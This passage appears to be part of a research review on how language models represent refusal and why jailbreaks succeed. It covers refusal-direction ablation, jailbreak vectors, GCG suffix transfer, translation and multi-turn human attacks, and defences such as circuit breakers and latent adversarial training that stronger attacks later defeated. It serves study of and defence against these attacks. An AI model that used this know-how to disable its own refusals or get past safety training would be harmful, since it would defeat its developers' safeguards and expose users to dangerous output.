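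Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma, Qwen and Llama model they tested. The least effective directions in a cone became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, though more slowly in larger models. Larger models may have more room for these directions, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model represents each token with 5,120 numbers and the 1.5-billion-parameter one uses 1,536.

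A cone can exist even if a model has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when the projection onto (0.71, 0.71) is above 5. A harmful request with activation (5, 5) has a projection of about 7.1, so the model refuses it. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 5), and removing (0, 1) leaves (5, 0). Both have a projection of about 3.5, so removing either direction, or any direction between them, stops the refusal. Although the two directions are perpendicular, removing either one disables the same mechanism by weakening its signal.

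### Independence beyond right angles

Removing one direction can also change the projection onto a perpendicular direction in a later layer. Suppose an activation is (2, 3), where the first number is its projection onto a direction r and the second is its projection onto a perpendicular direction v. Removing v gives (2, 0), which leaves the projection onto r unchanged. But if the next layer adds the second number to the first, the original activation becomes (5, 3) while the edited one stays at (2, 0), so removing v has reduced the projection onto r from 5 to 2.

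Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions r and v pass if, at every layer,

**removing v leaves cos(activation, r) unchanged, and removing r leaves cos(activation, v) unchanged.**

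Their search penalised changes in these cosines on harmful prompts, so the several directions it found are only approximately independent. Each was meant to be independent of the difference in means and of all earlier directions. Removing any of them stopped refusals far more often than removing a random direction, but directions found later were less effective. Each new direction had to meet more conditions, which made the search harder, but the models may also have only a few independent refusal directions. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

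Removing more independent directions from Gemma-2-2B at once increased attack success, which exceeded the rate from removing the difference in means once four were removed and then levelled off. Removing several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement, so the independent directions seem to contribute to refusal in different ways. However, Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target answers to find all the directions may have limited their search's ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

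### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Some categories involved harm, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others covered requests a model can't properly answer, such as incomplete questions or questions that treat it as a person with a body. For each category, they calculated a difference in means from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

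On Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The cosine was 0.92 between crime and hate speech, and 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests. Directions calculated from different samples of the same category usually had cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise alone does not explain the differences between categories.

A cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence here that the categories share a mechanism, even though it is far above chance. Ten of the 11 directions were computed using harmless prompts from the same source. If the averages for two refusal categories and the harmless average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two then meet at 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common.

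Steering gives better evidence. Joad and colleagues chose 200 test prompts so that the unsteered models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the highest strength on Gemma, all 11 directions raised both rates to at least 92%. This leaves little room for differences, so lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as human needed a strength of 60 to reach similar rates, 100% and 66%. The directions needed different amounts of steering but led to similar trade-offs. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception, as it barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

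The directions also changed the style of refusal. Steering Gemma along the direction for human-like requests made it explain that it was an AI, while the directions for harmful topics produced warnings about safety or ethics.

Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma, tested the model on prompts it had previously refused, and found larger differences between categories.

| Type of request | Still refused after removal |
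|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% |
| Help with crime | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% |
| Requests with no determinate answer | 45% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 45% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 45% |

Refusal in the last four categories must depend partly on something else. Llama and Qwen showed a similar pattern, although they refused only 11% and 15% of the incomplete requests after the removal.

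The prompts used to calculate a direction also had a large effect on how many refusals its removal reversed. In a test that pooled all the categories, removing a direction calculated from one set of safety prompts reversed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while removing one calculated from a differently filtered set from the same source reversed 75.8%. A failed removal may therefore mean only that researchers estimated the direction badly.

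Joad and colleagues also argue for a shared core, citing a direction drawn from all 11 categories that they say reversed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. In their detailed results, those figures come from directions based on other selections of prompts. Directions that sampled the 11 categories evenly reversed only 27% to 46% on average, so this part of the evidence is weaker than it appears in their summary.

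They found more support with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At Gemma's middle layer, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, compared with about 61 expected by chance. Steering needed only the top ten features, so the top 1,000 probably include many with little connection to refusal, which could inflate the overlap.

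### Matched prompts and a follow-up on Gemma

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoid the problem of a shared harmless average by building 213 sets of four prompts, each set on a single topic. One prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a detail about a fictional person, and another asks for something unsafe, such as private information about a real person. The other two are closely matched harmless versions, one for each of these prompts.

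Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. This is the best evidence here that the two kinds of refusal share a large component. But the overlap was uneven. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify the reason.

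In a follow-up on Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared harmful requests with attempts to make the model reveal its own instructions. The directions for the two kinds of request were about 75° apart. Removing sparse-autoencoder features aligned with the harm direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but refusal of attempts to reveal the instructions stayed at 100%. Removing features aligned with the second direction reduced refusal of those attempts to 35%, while refusal of harmful requests was still 95%.

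The drop to 35%, measured by a program that looked for refusal phrases, overstates how often the model complied. When a language model judged the same outputs, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40%, but evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%, leaving only 10% of outputs that were neither.

Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm direction while the model responded to attempts to extract its instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but used about four times as many safety-related words. They interpret their results as evidence for two distinct circuits. At a late layer, however, removing the harm features also weakened refusal of extraction attempts, so the two circuits may share some later processing. The experiments used 10 prompts per category to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test most of the effects, so the percentages are uncertain.

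### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues' direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by including harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that models refused.

They measured activations at two points: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template that marks the start of the model's turn. At the first point, activations for harmful requests tended to cluster whether or not the model refused. At the second, activations clustered by whether the model refused. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

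Zhao and colleagues tested whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. After each harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction, which makes models refuse ordinary requests, generally left the answer at "No".

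Training a model to comply with harmful requests changed its behaviour but left the harmfulness signal mostly intact. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal much more than the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that different classes of attack fall into separate regions when plotted by the strength of the two signals.

### One mechanism, several, or a shared core

Some refusals remained after Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues found independent refusal directions. These results don't fit the strictest single-mechanism account, in which every refusal depends on the same direction. Fully separate mechanisms are also hard to reconcile with the evidence, because steering along very different directions produces similar behaviour, and removing one direction can disable most safety refusals.

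A shared core with specialised parts fits better. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of several internal signals exceeds 8. If a harmful request produces signals of 4, 3 and 3, the total is 10 and the model refuses. Removing any one signal leaves at most 7, so the model no longer refuses. Adding enough of any signal to a harmless request causes a refusal, as in the steering experiments. If different kinds of request produce different mixtures of signals, removing the main safety signal can leave other refusals in place.

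This simple model also explains a weakness described in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026). The paper notes that several features contribute to refusal, but shows in four models that removing one direction is enough to disable it. It calls such refusal fail-open. With the same three signals but a threshold of 5, the simple model would still refuse after losing any one of them. Several signals therefore protect a model only if the remaining ones are strong enough to trigger refusal, which Coalson and Hong try to achieve through training.

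The three accounts make different predictions about a patch that strengthens a model's tendency to refuse.

| Account | Expected effect on routes not used to build the patch |
|---|---|
| One mechanism | Large reduction on every route that works by weakening refusal |
| Several separate mechanisms | Reduction only on routes that depend on the patched mechanism |
| Shared core with specialised parts | Reduction on most routes, but smaller where specialised parts matter more |

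The second prediction also depends on how the mechanisms combine, because their number alone doesn't show whether the attacker or the developer benefits. If any one of five mechanisms can produce a refusal, an attacker has to defeat all five, and the developer may be able to stop an attack by strengthening one. If a refusal requires all five, the attacker needs to defeat only one, so the developer has to protect them all.

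Obidov and colleagues' patch weakened two adaptive attacks even though its training set contained no jailbreaks. This result fits the first and third predictions better than the second. But the experiments on directions used openly available models, most of them small, and a larger or differently trained model might have more backup mechanisms.

### Directions and routes

The number of refusal directions doesn't determine the number of exploit routes. If a model refuses when the projection of its activations onto a single direction exceeds a threshold, any disguise for a harmful request that brings the projection below the threshold is a route, and there could be millions. One disguise could also reduce the projections onto several refusal directions at once.

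The 11 directions in Joad and colleagues' study represent different reasons for refusing, not different exploit routes. Each reason corresponds to a different failure, whereas the claim about patching concerns many routes to the same failure. A developer trying to stop a model from helping with crime may have to deal with thousands of ways to disguise a request, but mainly with one of the 11 reasons for refusing.

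Translation attacks show how a few internal weaknesses can produce many exploit routes. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages with four ways of altering a prompt, 72 combinations in all, and traced the failures to far fewer internal problems. Writing a language such as Korean or Hindi in the Latin alphabet weakened the model's representation of harm before it could trigger a refusal. When prompts were translated into languages less common in training data, the harm was often still detectable in the activations, but its projection onto the refusal direction was too small to trigger a refusal. Mixing languages within a prompt seemed to cause a third problem by disrupting how the model identified the language.

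The refusal mechanism remained intact in the translation attacks. But Ifebi and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each language, and the model may not be able to use a harm signal that a classifier can detect. If it can, strengthening the link between recognised harm and refusal could close many translation routes at once. This would help much less with prompts in an unfamiliar script, where the model has to recognise the harm first.

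## Whether different attacks work through the same internal change

Ifebi and colleagues traced 72 ways of altering a prompt to about three internal problems, but all 72 involved language. The premise that many exploit routes mean many causes also applies to role play, odd formatting rules and strings of meaningless tokens. Researchers who compared such varied attacks inside the same model have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

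### One vector against many attacks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well on a model, they calculated a jailbreak vector. This is the average activation on requests with the jailbreak minus the average on the same requests without it, measured in a middle layer at the end of the user's instruction. If two jailbreaks work in the same way, subtracting the vector of one from the model's activations should also stop the other.

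The vectors mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. This is weak evidence of a shared internal change, because the vectors all start from the same average, as in Joad and colleagues' comparison of refusal categories. The activations also clustered by type of jailbreak. Even GCG prompts formed a cluster, although each ended in a different string of gibberish.

The intervention gave much clearer results. For each type of attack, the researchers took 20 successful jailbreaks and subtracted each vector in turn while the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply. They also added the vectors to plain harmful requests. The table gives the range across jailbreak vectors, with random vectors of the same length for comparison. Each subtraction figure is an average over 12 to 14 types of attack, including the type the vector came from.

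| Model | Attacks still working, jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Plain requests answered, jailbreak vector added | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% | 34–83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% | 43–89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% | 41–69% | 19% |

On three of the models, the GCG vector stopped every attack tested, including role play and formatting tricks that look nothing like GCG's gibberish text. Random vectors left 57% to 71% of the attacks working, so disruption alone can't explain the effect. Some of the random vectors' apparent success also came from damaging the output. On Qwen, a random vector reduced one role-play attack's success rate to 30%, partly by making the model produce truncated answers.

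Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component, but general over-refusal could explain some of their result, and the random vectors don't rule that out. Subtracting a vector that weakens refusal makes the model refuse more, and subtracting enough of it might stop any attack, however the attack works. The successful jailbreaks in the test all carried harmful requests, so the results don't show how much of the effect was over-refusal. The study also left out multi-turn attacks and requests in encodings such as base64, which may keep the model from recognizing the harm at all.

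### Reduced perception of harm

Ball and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks may share a common component, which is a weakening of the model's internal signal of harm. To measure this signal, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping most of the words, and used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness direction. On most of the models, successful jailbreaks made activations align less with this direction. The reduction was largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT 7B.

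How much a jailbreak weakened the signal was only weakly linked to how often it succeeded. The link should be strong if weakening the signal explained why jailbreaks succeed. Two attacks that mixed the harmful request in with innocent writing tasks produced two of the largest reductions. They succeeded 79% and 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while an attack that had the model play an amoral character succeeded 97% of the time. On Qwen, a role play as an evil confidant weakened the signal relatively little but succeeded 97% of the time.

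The measurement may partly reflect refusal, because activations at the end of an instruction also carry information about whether the model will refuse. When the researchers averaged over the whole instruction instead, they reached similar conclusions, but the reductions were smaller on every model except MPT. Reducing the model's perception of harm is probably one of several ways jailbreaks work. Ball and colleagues allow for this, and Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest it.

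He, Wang and colleagues found in *JailbreakScope* that jailbreaks strengthened components that promote an affirmative reply and weakened those that promote refusal, across seven attacks and five models. They identified these components by their effect on the probability of contrasting words, such as "Sure" and "Sorry". Some such change is almost unavoidable when a model answers a request it would have refused, so attacks that begin differently inside the model could still produce this pattern.

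The case for a shared change is stronger within a single tactic. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tested each suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination, they measured how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without the suffix, how far the suffix pushed activations away from that direction, and how far it moved them in other directions.

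The push away from refusal was the strongest predictor of success on three of the models. In a regression that included all three measures, each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. On the fourth model, Vicuna, the request's starting position mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix came from and the new request explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

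The researchers then changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the average success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, which is evidence that the push helps cause success but leaves most failures unexplained. If each prompt counts as a separate route, the suffixes provide 10,000 routes per model, but they are all one tactic, and much of their success depends on one measurable change.

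### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) argue that different attacks exploit distinct features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, producing 10,800 attempts, and recorded the activations of five models at the last token of each prompt. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether an attempt would succeed. When the training and test sets contained the same attack types, the probes' accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

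The researchers next trained the probe without one of the ten most successful attacks and tested it on that attack. Guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy on four of the models was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. On Ministral, a model without explicit safety fine-tuning, it was 74% to 79%.

Low accuracy can have an explanation other than distinct features. A probe gives each prompt a score and predicts success if the score passes a cut-off. An unfamiliar attack might shift all the scores in one direction, making many predictions wrong even though successful prompts still score higher than failed ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether this has happened or the probe has learned nothing useful about the new attack. Kirch and colleagues also accept that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

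They also used the probes to adjust the models' activations until a probe would predict a failed or a successful attack. They tested this on 100 plain harmful requests, which the unmodified models answered 21% of the time on average. Adjusting activations towards failure with the best kind of probe cut this to 4.8%, and adjusting them towards success raised it to 41%. The probes had learned from a mixture of attacks but also affected undisguised requests, which fits poorly with purely attack-specific features. However, the researchers didn't run this test on attacks held out from training.

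### How both results can hold

A probe can fail on an attack that a jailbreak vector stops, even in the same model. Suppose a model refuses when two internal signals add up to more than 8. Attack A lowers the first signal and attack B lowers the second.

| Prompt | Signals | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (6, 6) | 12 | refuses |
| Attack A, strong version | (1, 6) | 7 | answers |
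| Attack A, weak version | (4, 6) | 10 | refuses |
| Attack B, strong version | (6, 1) | 7 | answers |
| Attack B, weak version | (6, 4) | 10 | refuses |

A probe trained on attack A learns to predict success when the first signal is low. In attack B that signal is always 6, so the probe predicts that both versions will fail, but the strong one succeeds.

The two prompts for attack A average (2.5, 6), and the plain request gives (6, 6), so the jailbreak vector for attack A is (−3.5, 0). Subtracting it from the strong version of attack B gives (9.5, 1), for a total of 10.5, and the model refuses. The vector stops attack B because refusal depends on the sum of the two signals, even though the attacks do different things.

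A patch that kept attack A from lowering the first signal would leave attack B working. Lowering the refusal threshold from 8 to 6 would stop both, but the model would also refuse more harmless requests. In terms of Menger's theorem, the routes are separate at the signals but share a node where the model adds the signals together. A vector that works across attacks is evidence for such a node, but it doesn't show that a patch built against one attack will stop another. Probes that fail across attacks are evidence that the attacks differ before the node, but they don't rule out a shared node.

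Whether attacks appear to work through the same internal change may also depend on when the signals are measured. *HARC* compares three attacks at a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At the end of the prompt, an attack that used a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Rewriting the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and hiding the request in code suppressed both. *HARC* also measures each type of attack at the point in the reply where its signals peaked. There, the persona and rewriting attacks produced signals close to those for ordinary harmful requests, while the code attack's signals were weaker and remained distinct.

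Kirch and colleagues used their probes on the prompt, where these attacks differ most. Ball and colleagues calculated their 2024 vectors from the prompt too, but they also subtracted them throughout the reply, where the attacks may have become more alike.

The attacks' convergence in the reply is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it looks. The researchers built the response-side harmfulness signal by comparing harmful text with harmless text, and the successful attacks all led to harmful text. They would therefore tend to converge on that measure even if they had nothing else in common.

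### Transfer between models

The same jailbreak often works on models from different companies. If jailbreaks exploited only accidental gaps in each company's safety data, they should rarely transfer this way.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this with 20 models from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses from each model to every prompt. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. They treated models that shared more neighbours as having more similar representations.

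Jailbreaks that were strong against one model tended to succeed on similar models, and no very similar pair of models had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity wasn't necessary for it. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then made models more similar by training a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student became more likely to work on the teacher, even though the student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request.

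This is good evidence that some weaknesses come from how models represent text in general, as Angell and colleagues argue. But training on a teacher's answers can also pass on its style and habits, so similar representations may not be the whole explanation. Similarity also can't explain why transfer works better in one direction, because the similarity between two models is the same whichever one comes first. In their suffix study, Ball and colleagues found that suffixes developed against Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse.

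Transfer between models is weak evidence of how many causes the attacks have, because 33 strategies could exploit 33 weaknesses that all the models share. It is better evidence of how long a weakness will last. If a weakness comes from general training, collecting different refusal examples may not remove it, regardless of how many routes exploit it.

### Resistance across many models

Experiments on individual models can show how attacks work, but testing whether the number of routes predicts resistance to patching requires comparing many models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been through training to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed the prompt and six that tampered with the model's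 activations or weights.

The results form a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. Principal component analysis tests whether a few combined scores can reproduce most of the differences between the rows. If the attacks were unrelated and varied equally, each score would account for about an eleventh of the variation, so three would account for 27%. Three scores actually accounted for 89%, and for 96% in a parallel test of jailbreaks on nine versions of the model. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

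The figures are weaker evidence for a few shared causes than they appear. With nine models, the analysis can produce at most eight components, so three will usually explain much of the variation. The analysis also gives more weight to attacks whose effects vary most. On the version with the best unlearning score, the most effective prompt attack raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26% to 28%, while the most effective tampering attack raised it to 66%. The leading component mainly separated two fine-tuning attacks from the rest, so it provides little evidence about whether prompt attacks have a common cause.

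Nearly all of the 65 versions were snapshots from different stages of eight training runs. Resistance to unrelated attacks could therefore rise together as training progresses, just as children's reading scores and running speeds rise together because both improve with age.

Other results from the same study suggest that the attacks are related but not interchangeable. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the worst-case success of prompt attacks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results using prompt attacks alone, and 0.83 when they could include tampering. The best combinations usually drew on several families of attack. The stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks also did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well on 60 as an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the research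 team. Tampering can therefore give a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve, without a count of those prompts.

All of these models came from one base model. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 models with publicly available weights and found that tampering could make each one highly harmful while keeping it useful. The most effective attacks differed between models. Base models differed from their instruction-tuned versions in a consistent way within a model series, but not across series. A small set of components that describes Llama variants may therefore not describe other families.

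Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied a much wider range of models, 82 from 24 providers, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They gave the models the same prompts, converted the responses into sentence embeddings, and placed models with similar responses close together on an eight-dimensional map. A new model's neighbours on the map helped predict how often attacks on it would succeed.

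For 79 of the models, the researchers compared these predictions with success rates on 2,622 prompts. Combining the map with results from 50 attack prompts identified the most susceptible quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would score about 0.25. Maps made from harmless prompts alone predicted attack success about as well as maps made from a typical category of harmful prompts. Susceptibility thus seems to be related to how a model responds in general, and a developer can estimate it without a list of exploit routes.

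Helm and colleagues also tested a simple patch, which added an example of a refused attack to the start of every prompt. They chose the best example for one model and tried it on others. The patch worked less well the further apart the models were on the map, with a rank correlation of −0.88. That figure comes from averages over ten distance bands, which hide much of the variation between individual models. On the models for which the researchers had chosen the examples, the patch also cut the share of harmless prompts answered from 73% to 41%. The gain in safety on attacks not used to choose the example was about equal to this drop.

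### The missing regression

Che and colleagues compare resistance to many attacks across many models, and Helm and colleagues also measure how much a patch helps. These two studies come closest to a statistical test of the claim, but neither uses the number of exploit routes as a predictor.

In a direct test, researchers would spend the same effort searching each of many models for working tactics. They would then patch one tactic per model with the same method and calculate the resistance ratio on the others. A regression could estimate whether that ratio rises with the number of tactics, as the claim predicts, after allowing for initial attack success and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. No study appears to have done this.

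The sample would need to be fairly large. A simple correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with 20 models, or about 0.22 with 79. Models on which the search finds nothing, such as the two on which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks, would drop out because the ratio can't be calculated for them. Weak safety training could produce both more routes and poorer results from patching, without either causing the other.

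Researchers could reduce that last problem by setting the number of routes themselves. They could adapt Bouger and colleagues' backdoor experiment by planting one, two, four or eight triggers for the same harmful behaviour in different copies of one model. In each copy with several triggers, they would patch one and measure how well the others still worked. The copies would differ in little except the number of routes, though planted triggers may behave differently from ordinary jailbreaks.

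## Defences that act where routes meet

Attacks that start differently may still have to pass through the same step before a model gives a harmful answer. A defence at that step should weaken all of them, including attacks nobody has found yet. One candidate is inside the model, where the activations that produce a harmful answer may look much the same whichever jailbreak was used. The convergence of attacks during the reply suggests this. The other candidate is the output, because every successful attack has to end in harmful text, which a filter can check.

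### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built a defence that acts inside the model. They argue that the representation a model uses to generate harmful text doesn't depend on which attack was used. If they are right, a developer needs examples of harmful outputs to build the defence, but no examples of jailbreaks.

The method uses a circuit breaker set, which contains harmful answers, and a retain set, which contains ordinary conversations and requests that only sound dangerous. A harmful request may already trigger a refusal in a model that refuses well, so for such models the researchers deleted the requests from the circuit breaker set and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing behaviour.

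Training starts with two copies of the model and changes only one of them. Both copies process the same text, and the program compares their activations using two losses:

- **on harmful text: rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original activation, new activation))**
- **on retained text: retain loss = distance between original and new activation**

Suppose the original model represents a piece of harmful text as (3, 4). The new copy starts out identical, so the cosine between the old and new activations is 1 and the loss is 1. Training turns the new activation away from the old one until they are at right angles, for example at (4, −3), where the cosine and the loss are both 0. Turning it further would make the cosine negative but leave the loss at 0, so the loss stops pushing the activations apart. Later layers learned to continue harmful text from (3, 4), not (4, −3), so the answer tends to break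 down into gibberish.

The retain loss does the opposite, penalising changes to the model's activations on harmless text. For example, moving an activation from (7, 1) to (4, −3) gives a loss of 5. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and shifts it steadily towards the retain loss until the two are weighted equally at the end.

Zou and colleagues tested the result on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using plain requests and nine kinds of attack. They compared it with a version of Mistral that other researchers had adversarially trained against GCG. The table gives attack success rates.

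| Attack | Mistral, no added defence | Mistral, trained against GCG | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, no added defence | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Adversarial training gave a ratio of 0.09 on GCG, the attack it used, and 0.86 on PAIR. Circuit breakers were slightly worse against GCG but much better against PAIR, and their ratios averaged 0.13 on Mistral and 0.10 on Llama. The comparison on Mistral is rough because the adversarially trained model also had different earlier training. Even so, circuit breakers weakened nine kinds of attack with a single change that used no jailbreaks, which is evidence against the premise that a patch removes one cause.

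The models with circuit breakers lost less than 1% on tests of general ability. Refusals in a sample of ordinary chat rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama.

Protection also depended on the kind of harm in the training set. When the researchers trained a separate version on each of six categories, each version resisted attacks best in its own category, and training on cybercrime carried over less to other categories than training on broader categories did. The defence therefore generalised better across routes to the same kind of harm than across different kinds of harm.

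### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, start from the fact that developers can't search all possible inputs. Their method keeps the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training but looks for attacks on the model's activations instead of its prompts:

**choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over requests x, of [the maximum, over changes δ no longer than ε, of loss(θ, activations(x) + δ)].**

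The inner search calculates which small change to the activations would increase the loss most, makes it, and repeats. If the total change is longer than ε, the program shortens it to ε. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version of this search against backdoors.

The limit ε determines which routes the training can cover. Suppose a model refuses when the projection of its activations onto the refusal direction is above 5, and a harmful request has a projection of 8. With ε set to 4, the search can lower the projection from 8 to 4, and the model answers. Training then has to make the model refuse at 4 too, for instance by lowering the threshold below 4. Afterwards, any prompt that lowers the projection by less than 4 fails, however it is worded. A prompt that lowers it by 6 may still work.

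In this simplified picture, the number of routes doesn't matter, only how far each one moves the activations. A developer can cover more routes by increasing ε, but eventually the protected region will include the activations of harmless requests, and the model will start refusing those requests too.

### Stronger attacks on both defences

A month after Zou and colleagues published their results, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) retested the two models with a stronger version of one of the original attacks. The attack changes the numbers that represent a prompt rather than its words, so it requires access to the model's internals. The original version had succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama, while the stronger version succeeded 57.2% and 51.7% of the time. Given up to 20 responses per request, the stronger version succeeded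 on every request for both models.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the defence neither created nor removed this weakness. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong as a test of closed models, whose users can only send text. It matters for models that anyone can download.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers only a chat window. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each tester had 30 minutes per request and could spread an attack over several messages. All four defences protected versions of Llama-3-8B. Among them, Cygnet is a closed model that combines circuit breakers with related methods, and DERTA trains the model's outputs instead of its activations.

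| Defence | Any of six automated attacks succeeds | Human testers succeed | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0%, as reported by Zou and colleagues | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |

More than 91% of the successful attacks took more than one message. Zou and colleagues designed and tested circuit breakers for single-message conversations, so these attacks fell outside the conditions they claimed to cover. Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks but worse against people, so the automated results are a poor guide even to how the defences rank.

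The study had no undefended model for comparison, so a resistance ratio can't be calculated from it. The human figures show that many routes remained open, but people might have succeeded more often without the defences. One tester found the model with latent adversarial training only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3 and said the same tactics worked on both. Another said a tactic they had relied on against Cygnet hardly ever worked on the model with latent adversarial training, but they then found a different one that did.

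Testers of circuit breakers reported signs of two opposite faults. One noticed that the gibberish seemed to appear only in response to certain terms, which suggests that the defence had partly learned to detect vocabulary instead of harm. Another reported that even a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the reply mentioned disease. A defence that acted where the routes meet would respond to harm and to nothing else.

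Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against circuit breakers, an automated search that learned from its failures succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Unlike Schwinn and Geisler's attack, it used text prompts.

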